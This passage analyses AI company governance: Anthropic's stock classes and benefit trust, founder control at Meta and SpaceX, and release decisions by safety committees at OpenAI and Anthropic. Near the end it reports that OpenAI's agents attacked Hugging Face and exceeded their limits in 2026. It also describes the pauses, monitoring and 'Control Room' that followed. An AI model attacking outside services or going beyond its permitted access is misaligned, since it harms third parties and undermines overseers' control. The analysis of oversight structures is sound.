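When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it created new classes of stock and gave the founders a permanent majority in most shareholder votes. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, and Lichtenberg's account of it.

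| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Only on certain limited matters" | No |
| F | Founder LLC, the founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
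| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The founders keep 50.1% of the vote no matter how much stock Anthropic issues or how many of their own shares they sell or give away. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. Anthropic warned investors that their interests may differ from those of the trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC report.

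Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and can skip some requirements that apply to other listed companies, including the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on its nominating committee.

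Her place on the committee would matter a great deal if the trust needed the committee's consent to fill any of its four seats, because the founders would then have influence over the seat that gives the trust its majority. The prospectus cover mentions no such condition, and both Stokel-Walker and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* say without qualification that the trust chooses four of the seven directors. But the prospectus describes the trust as "generally" having authority over those seats, which leaves room for exceptions. A committee that only suggests names would be harmless, so the important question is whether the charter lets it refuse the trust's choices.

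Employees vote with their Class E shares on "limited matters," which the cover doesn't list. It refers instead to a later chapter on the company's stock. The most important matter that might be included is the future of the trust. A vote on that would give staff a formal role in a conflict like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when staff had only practical power.

### Who can end the trust

According to NPR, ending the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore block it, and outside investors can't end the trust without the founders. Under the charter disclosed in 2024, by contrast, any shareholders who together held 85% of the votes could meet the shareholder threshold by themselves.

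It is much less clear how well the trust is protected against the founders if they are united. Founder LLC has voting rights, and its 50.1% share is a majority. If that share counts in the shareholder vote, the vote adds no protection when all seven founders agree, because they can win it on their own.

If the share does not count, the founders need substantial support from others. Together they own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Lichtenberg puts 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, so the founders hold roughly 10%. Their part of the Class A vote would be larger, since Class N shares are excluded, but they would probably still need both staff and outside investors.

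Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who wrote about the limits of AI companies' governance after the OpenAI crisis, told NPR that in a fight over safety the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". His remark suggests that the founders need employees' votes, through Class A or perhaps Class E, but he may have been describing only who was likely to be on each side. The documents that took effect with the offering should show whether the founders need those votes. Until someone has checked them, the safest assumption is that the founders can end the trust by themselves if all seven agree.

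### Counting the votes in a conflict

In November 2023, anxious investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there, and he told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could. The trust could elect only one director at the time. It can now elect four of seven, a majority, which favours Hadfield's answer.

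The counts below assume Delaware's default rules, under which four directors make a quorum on Anthropic's seven-seat board. The counts would change if Anthropic's bylaws required a supermajority to dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's reportedly do.

If the trust has filled all four of its seats and its directors agree to remove the chief executive, Dario Amodei, they can do so by four votes to three. The four make a quorum on their own, so the other directors can't block the vote by staying away. The founders' 50.1% wouldn't help him afterwards, because they can't use it to remove the trust's directors.

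He would still be a director, however, since only the general shareholders, and so in practice the founders, could remove him. The majority would be fragile, because if one of the four changed sides, as Ilya Sutskever did at OpenAI, that director could join the Amodeis and the third founder-backed director in voting four to three to reinstate him. At OpenAI, Sutskever's reversal alone could not restore Altman, because Altman had lost his board seat too.

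The trust has a defence that OpenAI's board lacked, because it could remove the director who had changed sides. The board would then be split three to three, and a motion to reinstate Amodei would fail on a tie. The trust's directors could keep him out while the trustees looked for a replacement director, but they would lose their quorum if the other three stayed away. They might then be unable to appoint a new chief executive, so they should agree on a successor before dismissing Amodei.

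The founders might also try to raise the number of votes needed for a dismissal, since shareholders in a Delaware company can normally amend its bylaws. If an amendment required five of the seven directors to agree, the four chosen by the trust could no longer dismiss anyone on their own. The trust is protected from this only if the charter prevents such a change or requires the trust's consent.

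With one trust seat vacant, the board could have split three to three in October 2026. The charter then in force gave the chief executive an extra vote to break ties on ordinary business decisions, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. A vacancy therefore turned a board with a trust majority into one where Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie on those decisions.

Anthropic planned a new charter for the offering, and whether it kept the tie-break also needs checking. Without the tie-break, a tied motion fails. Three directors could then block a release that needs the board's approval, but they couldn't stop one that management can make unless the board objects. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate for leaving release decisions to the board.

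Amodei would not need a casting vote to survive a motion for his own dismissal, because three votes out of six are not a majority. His opponents would have to exclude him. If a conflict-of-interest rule kept him out of the meeting, the trust's three directors would win by three to two. But if all three of the other directors stayed away, the trust's three could not make a quorum. Filling the vacant seat would solve both problems, and the trustees could prepare for a vacancy by choosing in advance a standby director who has already agreed to serve and has no conflicts to resolve.

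**If the founders split four to three,** the four would cast the Class F share's entire 50.1% of the vote, since a majority of the founders directs that share, according to The Straits Times. The other three would lose even if every public investor sided with them, because they would have only 49.9%. The four could replace any of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, including Amodei.

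Losing his seat would not end his job as chief executive, because that decision belongs to the board. But if the four replaced all three founder-backed directors with people who wanted him out, the new directors would need only one of the trust's directors to vote with them. So a quarrel among his oldest colleagues could also end his job, even if most of the trust's directors supported him.

If one founder abstained and the rest split three to three, there would be no majority. According to Lichtenberg, the Class F vote would then be divided in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes, so if 60% of those went one way, 60% of the Class F vote would too. Investors therefore have almost no power while the founders agree, but they decide three board seats when the founders are deadlocked. They have no such say over the trust's four seats.

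Some of these steps are much faster than others. The times in the table are estimates based on Delaware's default rules, except for the four-month figure, which comes from the trust's own record.

| Step | Votes needed | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| The board dismisses the chief executive | Four of seven directors | Hours at a regular meeting; perhaps several days if the bylaws require notice of a special one |
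| The trust removes one of its directors | Probably a majority of the trustees | A day or two, if it can act in writing |
| The trust fills an empty seat | Probably a majority of the trustees | Days with a standby candidate; more than four months after Kreps resigned |
| The founders replace one of the other directors | Four of seven founders | Hours to decide, then at least ten days' notice if shareholders must meet, and usually weeks |
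| The founders and shareholders end the trust | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders | At least several weeks, if shareholders must meet |

Four directors who agree could therefore act before the founders could change anything through a shareholder meeting. The vacancy among the trustees could slow the trust down, because the remaining four could split two to two over whether to remove a director. Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust includes no procedure for breaking such a tie.

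### After the founders leave

The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so it can outlast four departures. Each continuing founder has one vote. If three remained, two of them, possibly the Amodei siblings, could direct 50.1% of the general vote. Each departure concentrates control that Anthropic presents as shared by seven people.

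The founders' agreement may also determine whether a founder keeps his vote in Founder LLC after the board dismisses him. He would lose it if membership depends on working at Anthropic. Otherwise, a dismissed chief executive could help direct the controlling share against the people who dismissed him.

Reuters reports that once the share has gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Companies once commonly used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, because a bidder can replace only about a third of the directors in any year. The trust already has the power to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, so public shareholders could not win control of the board through an election even without staggered terms. The staggered terms would mainly slow them in replacing the other three.

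A staggered board could also limit the trust, because Delaware's default rule lets shareholders remove directors of such a board only for cause. The trust can now remove its directors without cause, as far as the prospectus cover indicates. Without an exception for Class T, it might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who had stopped taking the mission seriously.

The Class T share has no expiry date, but Reuters reports that Anthropic has planned for its loss. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the share, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions leave directors a lot of discretion, though, and the new owner would choose the directors.

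### What the founders and staff stand to lose

The founders justify the trust by arguing that public benefit status permits directors to protect people outside the company but gives them little reason to do so. The trust makes most directors accountable to someone besides ordinary shareholders. Anthropic expected it to stay out of daily business and focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that leaders have reason to test future models carefully instead of rushing them to market.

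The founders justify their own 50.1% on the grounds that they are, in the prospectus's words, "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together, have stayed together since, and have pledged most of their wealth to charity. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe.

Frazier, who calls the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", describes the choice of trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Only one of those trustees remains, so the concern about independence has weakened, but it persists because each group of trustees chooses the next and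 must first consult the chief executive.

Tallarita is more worried about money. Trustees cannot profit from Anthropic's success, but nearly everyone who would carry out the decisions of the directors they choose can. NPR reported that when the company listed, each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion and its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares. That averages about $44 million per employee, or at most about $17 million for non-founders if the total includes the founders' stakes. A dismissal that cut the share price by 30% would cost the staff about $70 billion on paper.

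Anthropic's staff can now sell shares on a public market, so they don't depend on a private share sale as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. But on the first day, employees who weren't founders could sell at most 10% of their holdings, which left the rest at risk. A public share price also lets everyone see the cost of a dispute within minutes.

A falling share price also means employees give up less money by leaving. In the earlier worked example, an employee with the ordinary outside offer did better by leaving once 60% of her colleagues had left. If the shares drop 30% on the news of a dismissal, before anyone has left, that threshold falls to about 43%. The shares would fall on the first day of trading after the announcement, probably before the new chief executive had met most of the staff.

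The best evidence for the design is a delayed release. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model after internal tests revealed the model's hacking abilities, and it waited until June to release a model of the same class for general use, with extra safeguards. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay, but that they did so when "they felt they were leading the pack". Delaying is easiest when everyone at the top supports it and the company thinks it is ahead.

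There is no public record of the trust overruling Anthropic's management. This doesn't prove that the trust is weak, since trustees who choose sensible directors and raise concerns in private may never need to overrule anyone. But the agreement over Mythos doesn't show how the board would vote if the founders wanted to release a model and the trust's directors did not, or whether staff would accept the result.

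## Leaving control with a founder or a parent company

At Anthropic, four of the seven founders have to agree before they can use their controlling share. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, decides alone, as does Elon Musk, who has the same roles at SpaceX. SpaceX took over Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares that June. Both men hold most of their votes through shares that carry ten votes each, while shares sold to the public carry one.

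### Turning 13% of the shares into 61% of the votes

Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's ten-vote shares. The table uses share counts as of 1 April 2026 from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent to shareholders before their annual meeting.

| | One-vote shares | Ten-vote shares | Part of all shares | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | 0.6 million | 341.8 million | 13.5% | 60.8% |
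| Everyone else | 2,195.4 million | 0.6 million | 86.5% | 39.2% |

The general rule is short. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of a company, in shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote. The founder has a majority when *kf* > 1 − *f*, or

*f* > 1/(*k* + 1).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder needs one-eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%, to hold half the votes. Zuckerberg could sell almost a third of his shares and keep control, assuming that each ten-vote share becomes a one-vote share when he sells it. Or Meta could issue about 1.2 billion new one-vote shares, more than half as many as it has now, before his votes fell to 50%.

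Meta's directors have the formal authority to dismiss Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive, and all of them except him count as independent under stock exchange rules. But he can vote them out and elect directors who will reinstate him. Eldon Klaassen tried this at Allegro and fell one seat short, because he had promised some of the seats to his investors. Meta's two classes of shares vote together, so outside investors have no reserved seats they could use to stop Zuckerberg.

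Outside shareholders cannot change the arrangement by voting either. NorthStar Asset Management's pension fund has proposed that Meta move to one vote per share within about seven years. It claims that 88% of outside shareholders backed the idea in 2025. According to Meta (2026), 92% of the possible votes were present at its May 2026 meeting. If all of Zuckerberg's shares were among them, he had about 66% of the votes present. At that turnout, a proposal with 88% outside support would get about 30% of the total and look like a heavy defeat. The treasurer of Illinois and a Schroders fund asked Meta to publish separate results for each share class, but the board opposed this as unnecessary.

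### A chief executive whom the board cannot dismiss

SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk, even temporarily. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, removing him as a director, chairman or chief executive requires the approval of a majority of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. He was due to own about 92% of them after the offering. Wang and Binnie, who reported the clause for Reuters in April 2026, wrote that Musk would effectively be voting on his own removal.

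The Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up. The prospectus names eight directors, so on a board of that size Musk chooses five by himself. He can also remove those five without cause as soon as he signs a document, because Class B holders can act in writing without a meeting or notice. By comparison, Anthropic's founders would need at least ten days if they had to call a shareholder meeting.

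After the listing, Musk held about 82% of the total vote with 46% of the stock. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger* put his share of the vote at about 85% in November 2026. Part of the gap may come from 350 million Class B shares that he has an option to buy, since including them raises the prospectus figure to 84.4%.

Musk votes some SpaceX shares that he has not yet earned. The company has granted him 1.3 billion Class B shares that become his only if it reaches a series of market values. It must also establish a permanent colony of a million people on Mars for him to earn a billion of them, and build enormous data centres in space for him to earn the rest. These unearned shares carry 13 billion votes, compared with 7.4 billion for all of SpaceX's one-vote shares combined.

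SpaceX's charter lets Class B holders elect most of the board for as long as any Class B shares exist, however small their stake. People other than Musk own only about 477 million Class B shares, so he could control the class with slightly more than that, or about 3.6% of SpaceX's stock. Even if he sold every share he has earned, his unearned shares would let him choose most of the directors and block his own dismissal.

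Shareholders would also find it difficult to sue. SpaceX is a Texas company, and under its bylaws shareholders need 3% of the shares to sue directors on the company's behalf. At the expected offer price of $135, that is about $53 billion of stock, compared with the $2 million needed to sue Anthropic's directors for ignoring its public benefit. SpaceX's shareholders would then have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law.

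Musk also has considerable practical power. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's charter lets him run businesses that compete with it. If the directors refused him something, he could pursue it at another of his companies.

### How xAI gave up its public benefit status

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. In *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, Peterson linked the choice to Musk's long-standing concern about the effects of AI. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report.

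xAI ended that status on 9 May 2024, during Musk's legal fight with OpenAI over its own mission. It made no announcement. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relays CNBC's discovery of the change in state records the following year. Meanwhile, xAI's own lawyers were still calling it a PBC in a court case in May 2025, and Fortune (2025) listed it as one that same month. The company did not respond to questions about the change, so its reasons are unknown.

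OpenAI spent most of a year negotiating with two attorneys general over its restructuring, while campaigners and former employees objected in public. xAI had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect, and few people outside the company knew about the change there. By the time it was reported, xAI had already merged with the social network X. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation.

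Dropping benefit corporation status probably made little legal difference at xAI, because only shareholders can normally enforce a benefit corporation's duties and Musk controlled the company. The public lost an annual report and any reassurance the label had given. A founder who wants such a commitment to last could give an outside body the right to be told of any change in advance, a right that California's attorney general has at OpenAI.

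### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014, and DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had sought an independent legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. Instead, a review council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

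Olson described the outcome as part of a wider effort by Google and other large technology companies to tighten their control over AI research. DeepMind had little to bargain with. It had lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent had forgiven a debt of about £1.1 billion. The founders would have had much more leverage in 2014, when they could still refuse to sell.

In 2023 Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. Google put Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, in charge, reporting to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai can replace Hassabis as he can any other senior manager. Alphabet's board can overrule or dismiss Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

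This arrangement would handle some crises well. If the head of the laboratory lied about a safety test, Pichai could dismiss him the same day, and Google would keep paying the staff and running the computers. But Pichai could just as easily dismiss a head he considered too cautious. Nobody at the laboratory would have a formal right to object, though the researchers could leave together for a rival.

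### When founders fall out

Mira Murati, OpenAI's interim chief executive for two days in 2023, started Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. The Information and the Financial Times reported that year that her vote on its board outweighed the votes of all the other directors combined. If so, the other directors could not dismiss her against her will even if they all agreed, whereas four directors were able to dismiss Sam Altman from OpenAI.

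On 14 January 2026, Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. Within hours, OpenAI said it was rehiring Zoph, co-founder Luke Metz and their colleague Sam Schoenholz. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had left for Meta in October 2025. Accounts of what caused the January split conflict. Murati kept her job and named a new technology chief that day, but she could not use her board votes to keep her co-founders at the company.

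Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then changed his mind, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with Daniel Gross, who became chief executive, and Daniel Levy. In June 2025 CNBC reported that Meta had tried to buy the company, that Sutskever had turned it down, and that Meta was recruiting Gross instead. Gross left at the end of the month. On 3 July Sutskever announced that he had taken over as chief executive, with Levy as president, and that the technical team would continue to report to him.

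That handover was quick because the successor was a founder whom the researchers already worked for. It might have been much harder if Sutskever had left instead. Both companies were small and young, so they are limited evidence about a company with thousands of staff. But they suggest that founder control secures the leader's own position but does little to keep other leaders from leaving.

### The case for one person in charge

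A founder with most of the votes could have prevented OpenAI's crisis. A board that cannot dismiss the chief executive has no reason to plan his removal in secret, and staff have no reason to threaten to resign unless the board reinstates him. Microsoft could still have offered everyone a job, but it could not have used the offer to get new directors appointed.

A further argument for founder control applies to companies that build dangerous technology. If researchers find a serious flaw the day before a profitable release, a controlling founder can cancel the release within an hour, without winning four votes on a seven-member board or persuading investors that the loss is worthwhile. The investors bought their shares knowing that they could not overrule the founder. If the founder releases the model anyway and it does harm, everybody knows who made the decision, whereas board members can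 blame one another, the management or the wording of the mission.

Musk has used a version of this argument about Tesla, where he has only about 20% of the votes. IBTimes UK's *Experts Call Elon Musk's 'Enormous Robot Army' a Total Distraction* quotes him asking investors in October 2025 whether, if he built a robot army, he could "just be ousted at some point in the future". A founder who fears misuse of the technology has a sensible reason not to leave it to whoever buys the most shares. But Charles Elson, a corporate governance scholar at the University of Delaware, said Musk's pay package was really about "complete control". A merger of Tesla and SpaceX, which committees at both companies are examining, could give him that control. Barclays estimated that Musk might own 37% of the combined company and hold 56% of its votes.

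*SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Tian, 2026) notes that Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used similar power to fund decade-long bets that paid off, but many other founders used it to entrench failure.

The argument holds only if the founder has good judgement. The votes that let him cancel a release within an hour also let him order one just as quickly, even if every researcher and director objects. Even if he does not have to please investors, he may still rush to beat a rival or protect his own fortune. Making him clearly responsible does little good if nobody inside the company can hold him to account. Directors who depend on him for their seats also have less reason to bring him bad news, so he may learn about a problem late.

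Founder control might therefore be safer or more dangerous depending on whether the investors or the founder are the reckless ones, and a designer can't know which it will be in ten years. OpenAI's 2023 structure had serious faults, but it forced an inquiry into the chief executive's conduct, whereas nobody at SpaceX could force one on Musk in the same way.

### What the research on dual-class shares can tell a designer

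Dual-class companies, which have two or more classes of shares, have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of US companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Ritter also compared technology companies that have listed since 1980 with similar stocks. Three years after listing, the dual-class companies were ahead by about 19 percentage points, and the companies with a single class were 2.4 points behind.

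These figures favour founder control, but a founder needs a strong position to demand extra votes from investors. Dual-class shares may therefore go to companies that were already promising, which would produce the same pattern even if the shares had no effect. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a once-brilliant founder stays too long.

Studies over longer periods are less favourable. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared US dual-class companies with similar single-class ones from the time they listed. Dual-class companies had higher valuations at first, on average, but the advantage disappeared within six to ten years. Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, examined 157 dual-class listings in his 2018 speech *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. Seventy-one had a sunset, a rule that ends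 the extra voting rights after a set time or event. Seven or more years after listing, the companies without a sunset traded at a significant discount to those with one.

The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of US pension funds and other asset owners, recommends phasing out special votes within seven years. Under that rule, Zuckerberg's special votes would have ended in 2019 and Musk's would end in 2033. The Council also wrote to Musk and his board before the listing (*Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Meta's board cites unnamed studies that it says show such voting structures do not hinder performance.

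None of this research measures safety. A share price reflects harm to outsiders only if investors expect the company to pay for it, so a reckless AGI developer could look good in Ritter's data for years. There have also been too few AGI developers to study as a group. The research is useful mainly as evidence that a founder's judgement, or at least its value to investors, tends to decline over time. A similar decline in judgement about safety seems plausible, but nobody has tested it.

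A sunset clause that ends a founder's special votes after seven years leaves the founder in control for a long time by the standards of AI. When the votes end, control passes to ordinary shareholders, who may care less about safety than the founder did. An AGI developer could avoid this by writing its charter so that the founder's right to choose directors passes to a trust on the same date.

### Resignation, death and incapacity

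A sunset can also depend on an event. An Anthropic founder can lose his place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for cause, according to The Straits Times. SpaceX's rules are looser. Class B shares normally become one-vote shares when a holder transfers them, but Musk can pass them to relatives, certain trusts and other permitted recipients, who keep all ten votes per share, so heirs who have never worked at the company could inherit control of it.

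A founder's incapacity could be more urgent than death, because it can begin before anyone agrees that it has. If Musk became unable to make decisions, SpaceX's directors could run the business from day to day, but they would still need Class B votes to remove him as chief executive. Musk is the trustee of a revocable trust that holds about two-thirds of the Class B shares. His successor as trustee could presumably vote those shares to dismiss him and choose most of the board. Zuckerberg is likewise the sole trustee of a trust that controls many of his Meta shares.

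A trust agreement normally names a successor trustee and says who decides that the first one can no longer serve. If a founder controls an AGI developer through a trust, those private provisions may matter more than anything in the bylaws. The directors should know the provisions, who would have to certify the founder's incapacity, and who could stop a model release while that incapacity was in dispute. They should also ask the founder to agree to an acting chief executive in advance.

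## Giving safety committees the information and power to act

Dismissing a chief executive is a drastic way to stop an unsafe release. A safety committee can block the release and leave the chief executive in the job, which gives staff and investors much less to fight about. To do this, the committee needs the authority to stop a release and enough information to judge when it should.

### Advising, auditing, delaying and stopping

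Companies use the word "committee" for bodies with very different powers. An advisory body gives opinions that managers can ignore. An audit body checks whether managers follow the company's rules and reports to the board, but it can't change the managers' decisions. A body that can delay a release can hold it until managers make specific fixes. A body that can stop a release can block it even after managers make those fixes and the model passes every test the company has set.

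| Power | Example | Who appoints it | What it may see | Who can overrule or abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | Test results and plans for safeguards | The chief executive, who can decide without it |
| Audit | An internal audit team | The board, usually through its audit committee | Any company record, if the board has given it that right | Managers can reject its advice; only the board should be able to remove its head |
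| Delay | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2024 | OpenAI's board | Safety assessments and briefings from the company | The board |
| Stop | The same committee under the 2025 agreement with California | Presumably the OpenAI Foundation's board | The same, and its chair can attend the company's board meetings | The Foundation's board could probably change its members, but abolishing it would probably breach the agreement |

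Advisory bodies have little protection, as Google showed in 2019. That March, it announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI, which was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. The dispute was about the council's membership, not its advice, but Google had chosen every member and could end the council alone, so the council had no way to prevent its own dissolution.

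*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, 2023) lists the main design choices for such bodies: what the body is responsible for, what legal form it has, who sits on it, whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it gets. A company can be generous on one of these and still leave the body useless. For example, binding decisions don't help much if the members have no staff and see only what managers send them.

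### How OpenAI decides to release a model

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for the most severe risks, sets out the first four steps below and part of the fifth.

1. Before a release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities and put the results in a report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has reached a threshold. "High" means that it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" that it could create a new kind of threat. The group can ask for deeper testing first.
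3. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can accept whatever risk remains.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it. Under the agreement with California, as Stokel-Walker explains, the committee can also require safety changes or halt a release that meets the company's own thresholds.

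Sam Altman has a large role before the committee acts. He or his delegate appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. He can also act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Changes to the framework go through the same process, so he makes management's final decision on the rules as well as on each release.

One of those rules, which could matter a lot in a race, lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Managers under commercial pressure would judge most of these conditions, so a committee could usefully insist on checking them before OpenAI lowers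 its safeguards.

OpenAI's safety committee began as an advisory body that included Altman. In September 2024 he left it, and it gained the power to delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's safety concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says that the committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model and will receive regular reports on later models.

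Kolter said in November 2025 that the agreements with California and Delaware largely confirmed powers the committee already had. In an interview carried in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The agreement gives it more power than that. His wording may mean nothing, but a chair who thinks the committee can only request delays might use its power differently from one who thinks it can order them.

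Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. If the four earlier members have all stayed, it has five members, three of whom also sit on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano would then need one of those three to vote with them to halt a release by majority.

The framework has a more basic weakness: a release does not need the committee's approval. If the members are badly informed, divided or unable to meet in time, the chief executive's decision stands. OpenAI could require the committee's written consent before releasing a model at the Critical level. That would slow some releases, and a timid committee might block a model that would have done more good than harm. But Critical models should be rare enough for the committee to study each one, and managers would have a strong reason to send it good information quickly.

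### Who paused training in 2026

OpenAI paused training several times between July and September 2026 and then shelved a model, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and later exceeded their limits in other ways. The table shows who explained each decision in public.

| Decision | Public explanation |
|---|---|
| In July, stop the most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | A company post with no named author |
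| Pause part of the training of its latest models for two weeks | Company posts; Altman on X |
| Hold back the largest planned training run until 28 August | Company posts |
| In September, stop training and evaluating its most capable models | Company statements |
| Shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems |

None of these explanations identifies who made the decision. OpenAI's August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), uses "we" throughout and never mentions the Safety and Security Committee. The same is true of OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't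 quite meet the bar", and Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the concerns to the company's researchers.

Under the framework, Altman or his delegate would normally make the decision. The pause was not entirely voluntary, since Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development when a model reached the Critical level. In early August, OpenAI had come to think that a model called Astra might have reached it. OpenAI had also stated in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but it did not announce the rewrite until 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document still dated from 2023 at that point.

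There is no public evidence that the committee has ever halted a release or a training run. Kolter refused in 2025 to say whether it had, because its proceedings are confidential. This silence is weak evidence either way. The committee might have demanded the pauses privately, managers might have acted early because they knew it could step in, or the committee might have heard about the decisions after managers had made them. Christiano wrote when he joined that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but nobody outside OpenAI can apply that test to its safety committee. The committee could publish how many releases it has delayed each year, and why, without revealing anything about how to misuse a model.

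Some emergencies move too fast for a committee to respond. OpenAI's monitoring system pages its safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't rule out the danger within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI later built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November safety policy. The September halt lasted 11 days, according to the same report.

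Staff should have the power to stop a training run in seconds without asking a director. The safety committee would be more useful in deciding when to restart, because by then there is time to read the evidence, and managers who have lost weeks of training are eager to resume. OpenAI has said it restarted its largest run on 28 August after setting new safety and security requirements. It has not said who confirmed that the run met them.

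### Anthropic's policy officer and board committee

Anthropic's October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* brought a second person into the decision at an earlier stage by requiring a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve training and release decisions that depended on safety assessments. The officer and the chief executive made the final decision together. Before going ahead, they had to share it and the supporting reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so anyone judging the company today would need to check whether the current version still requires both approvals and notice to the trust.

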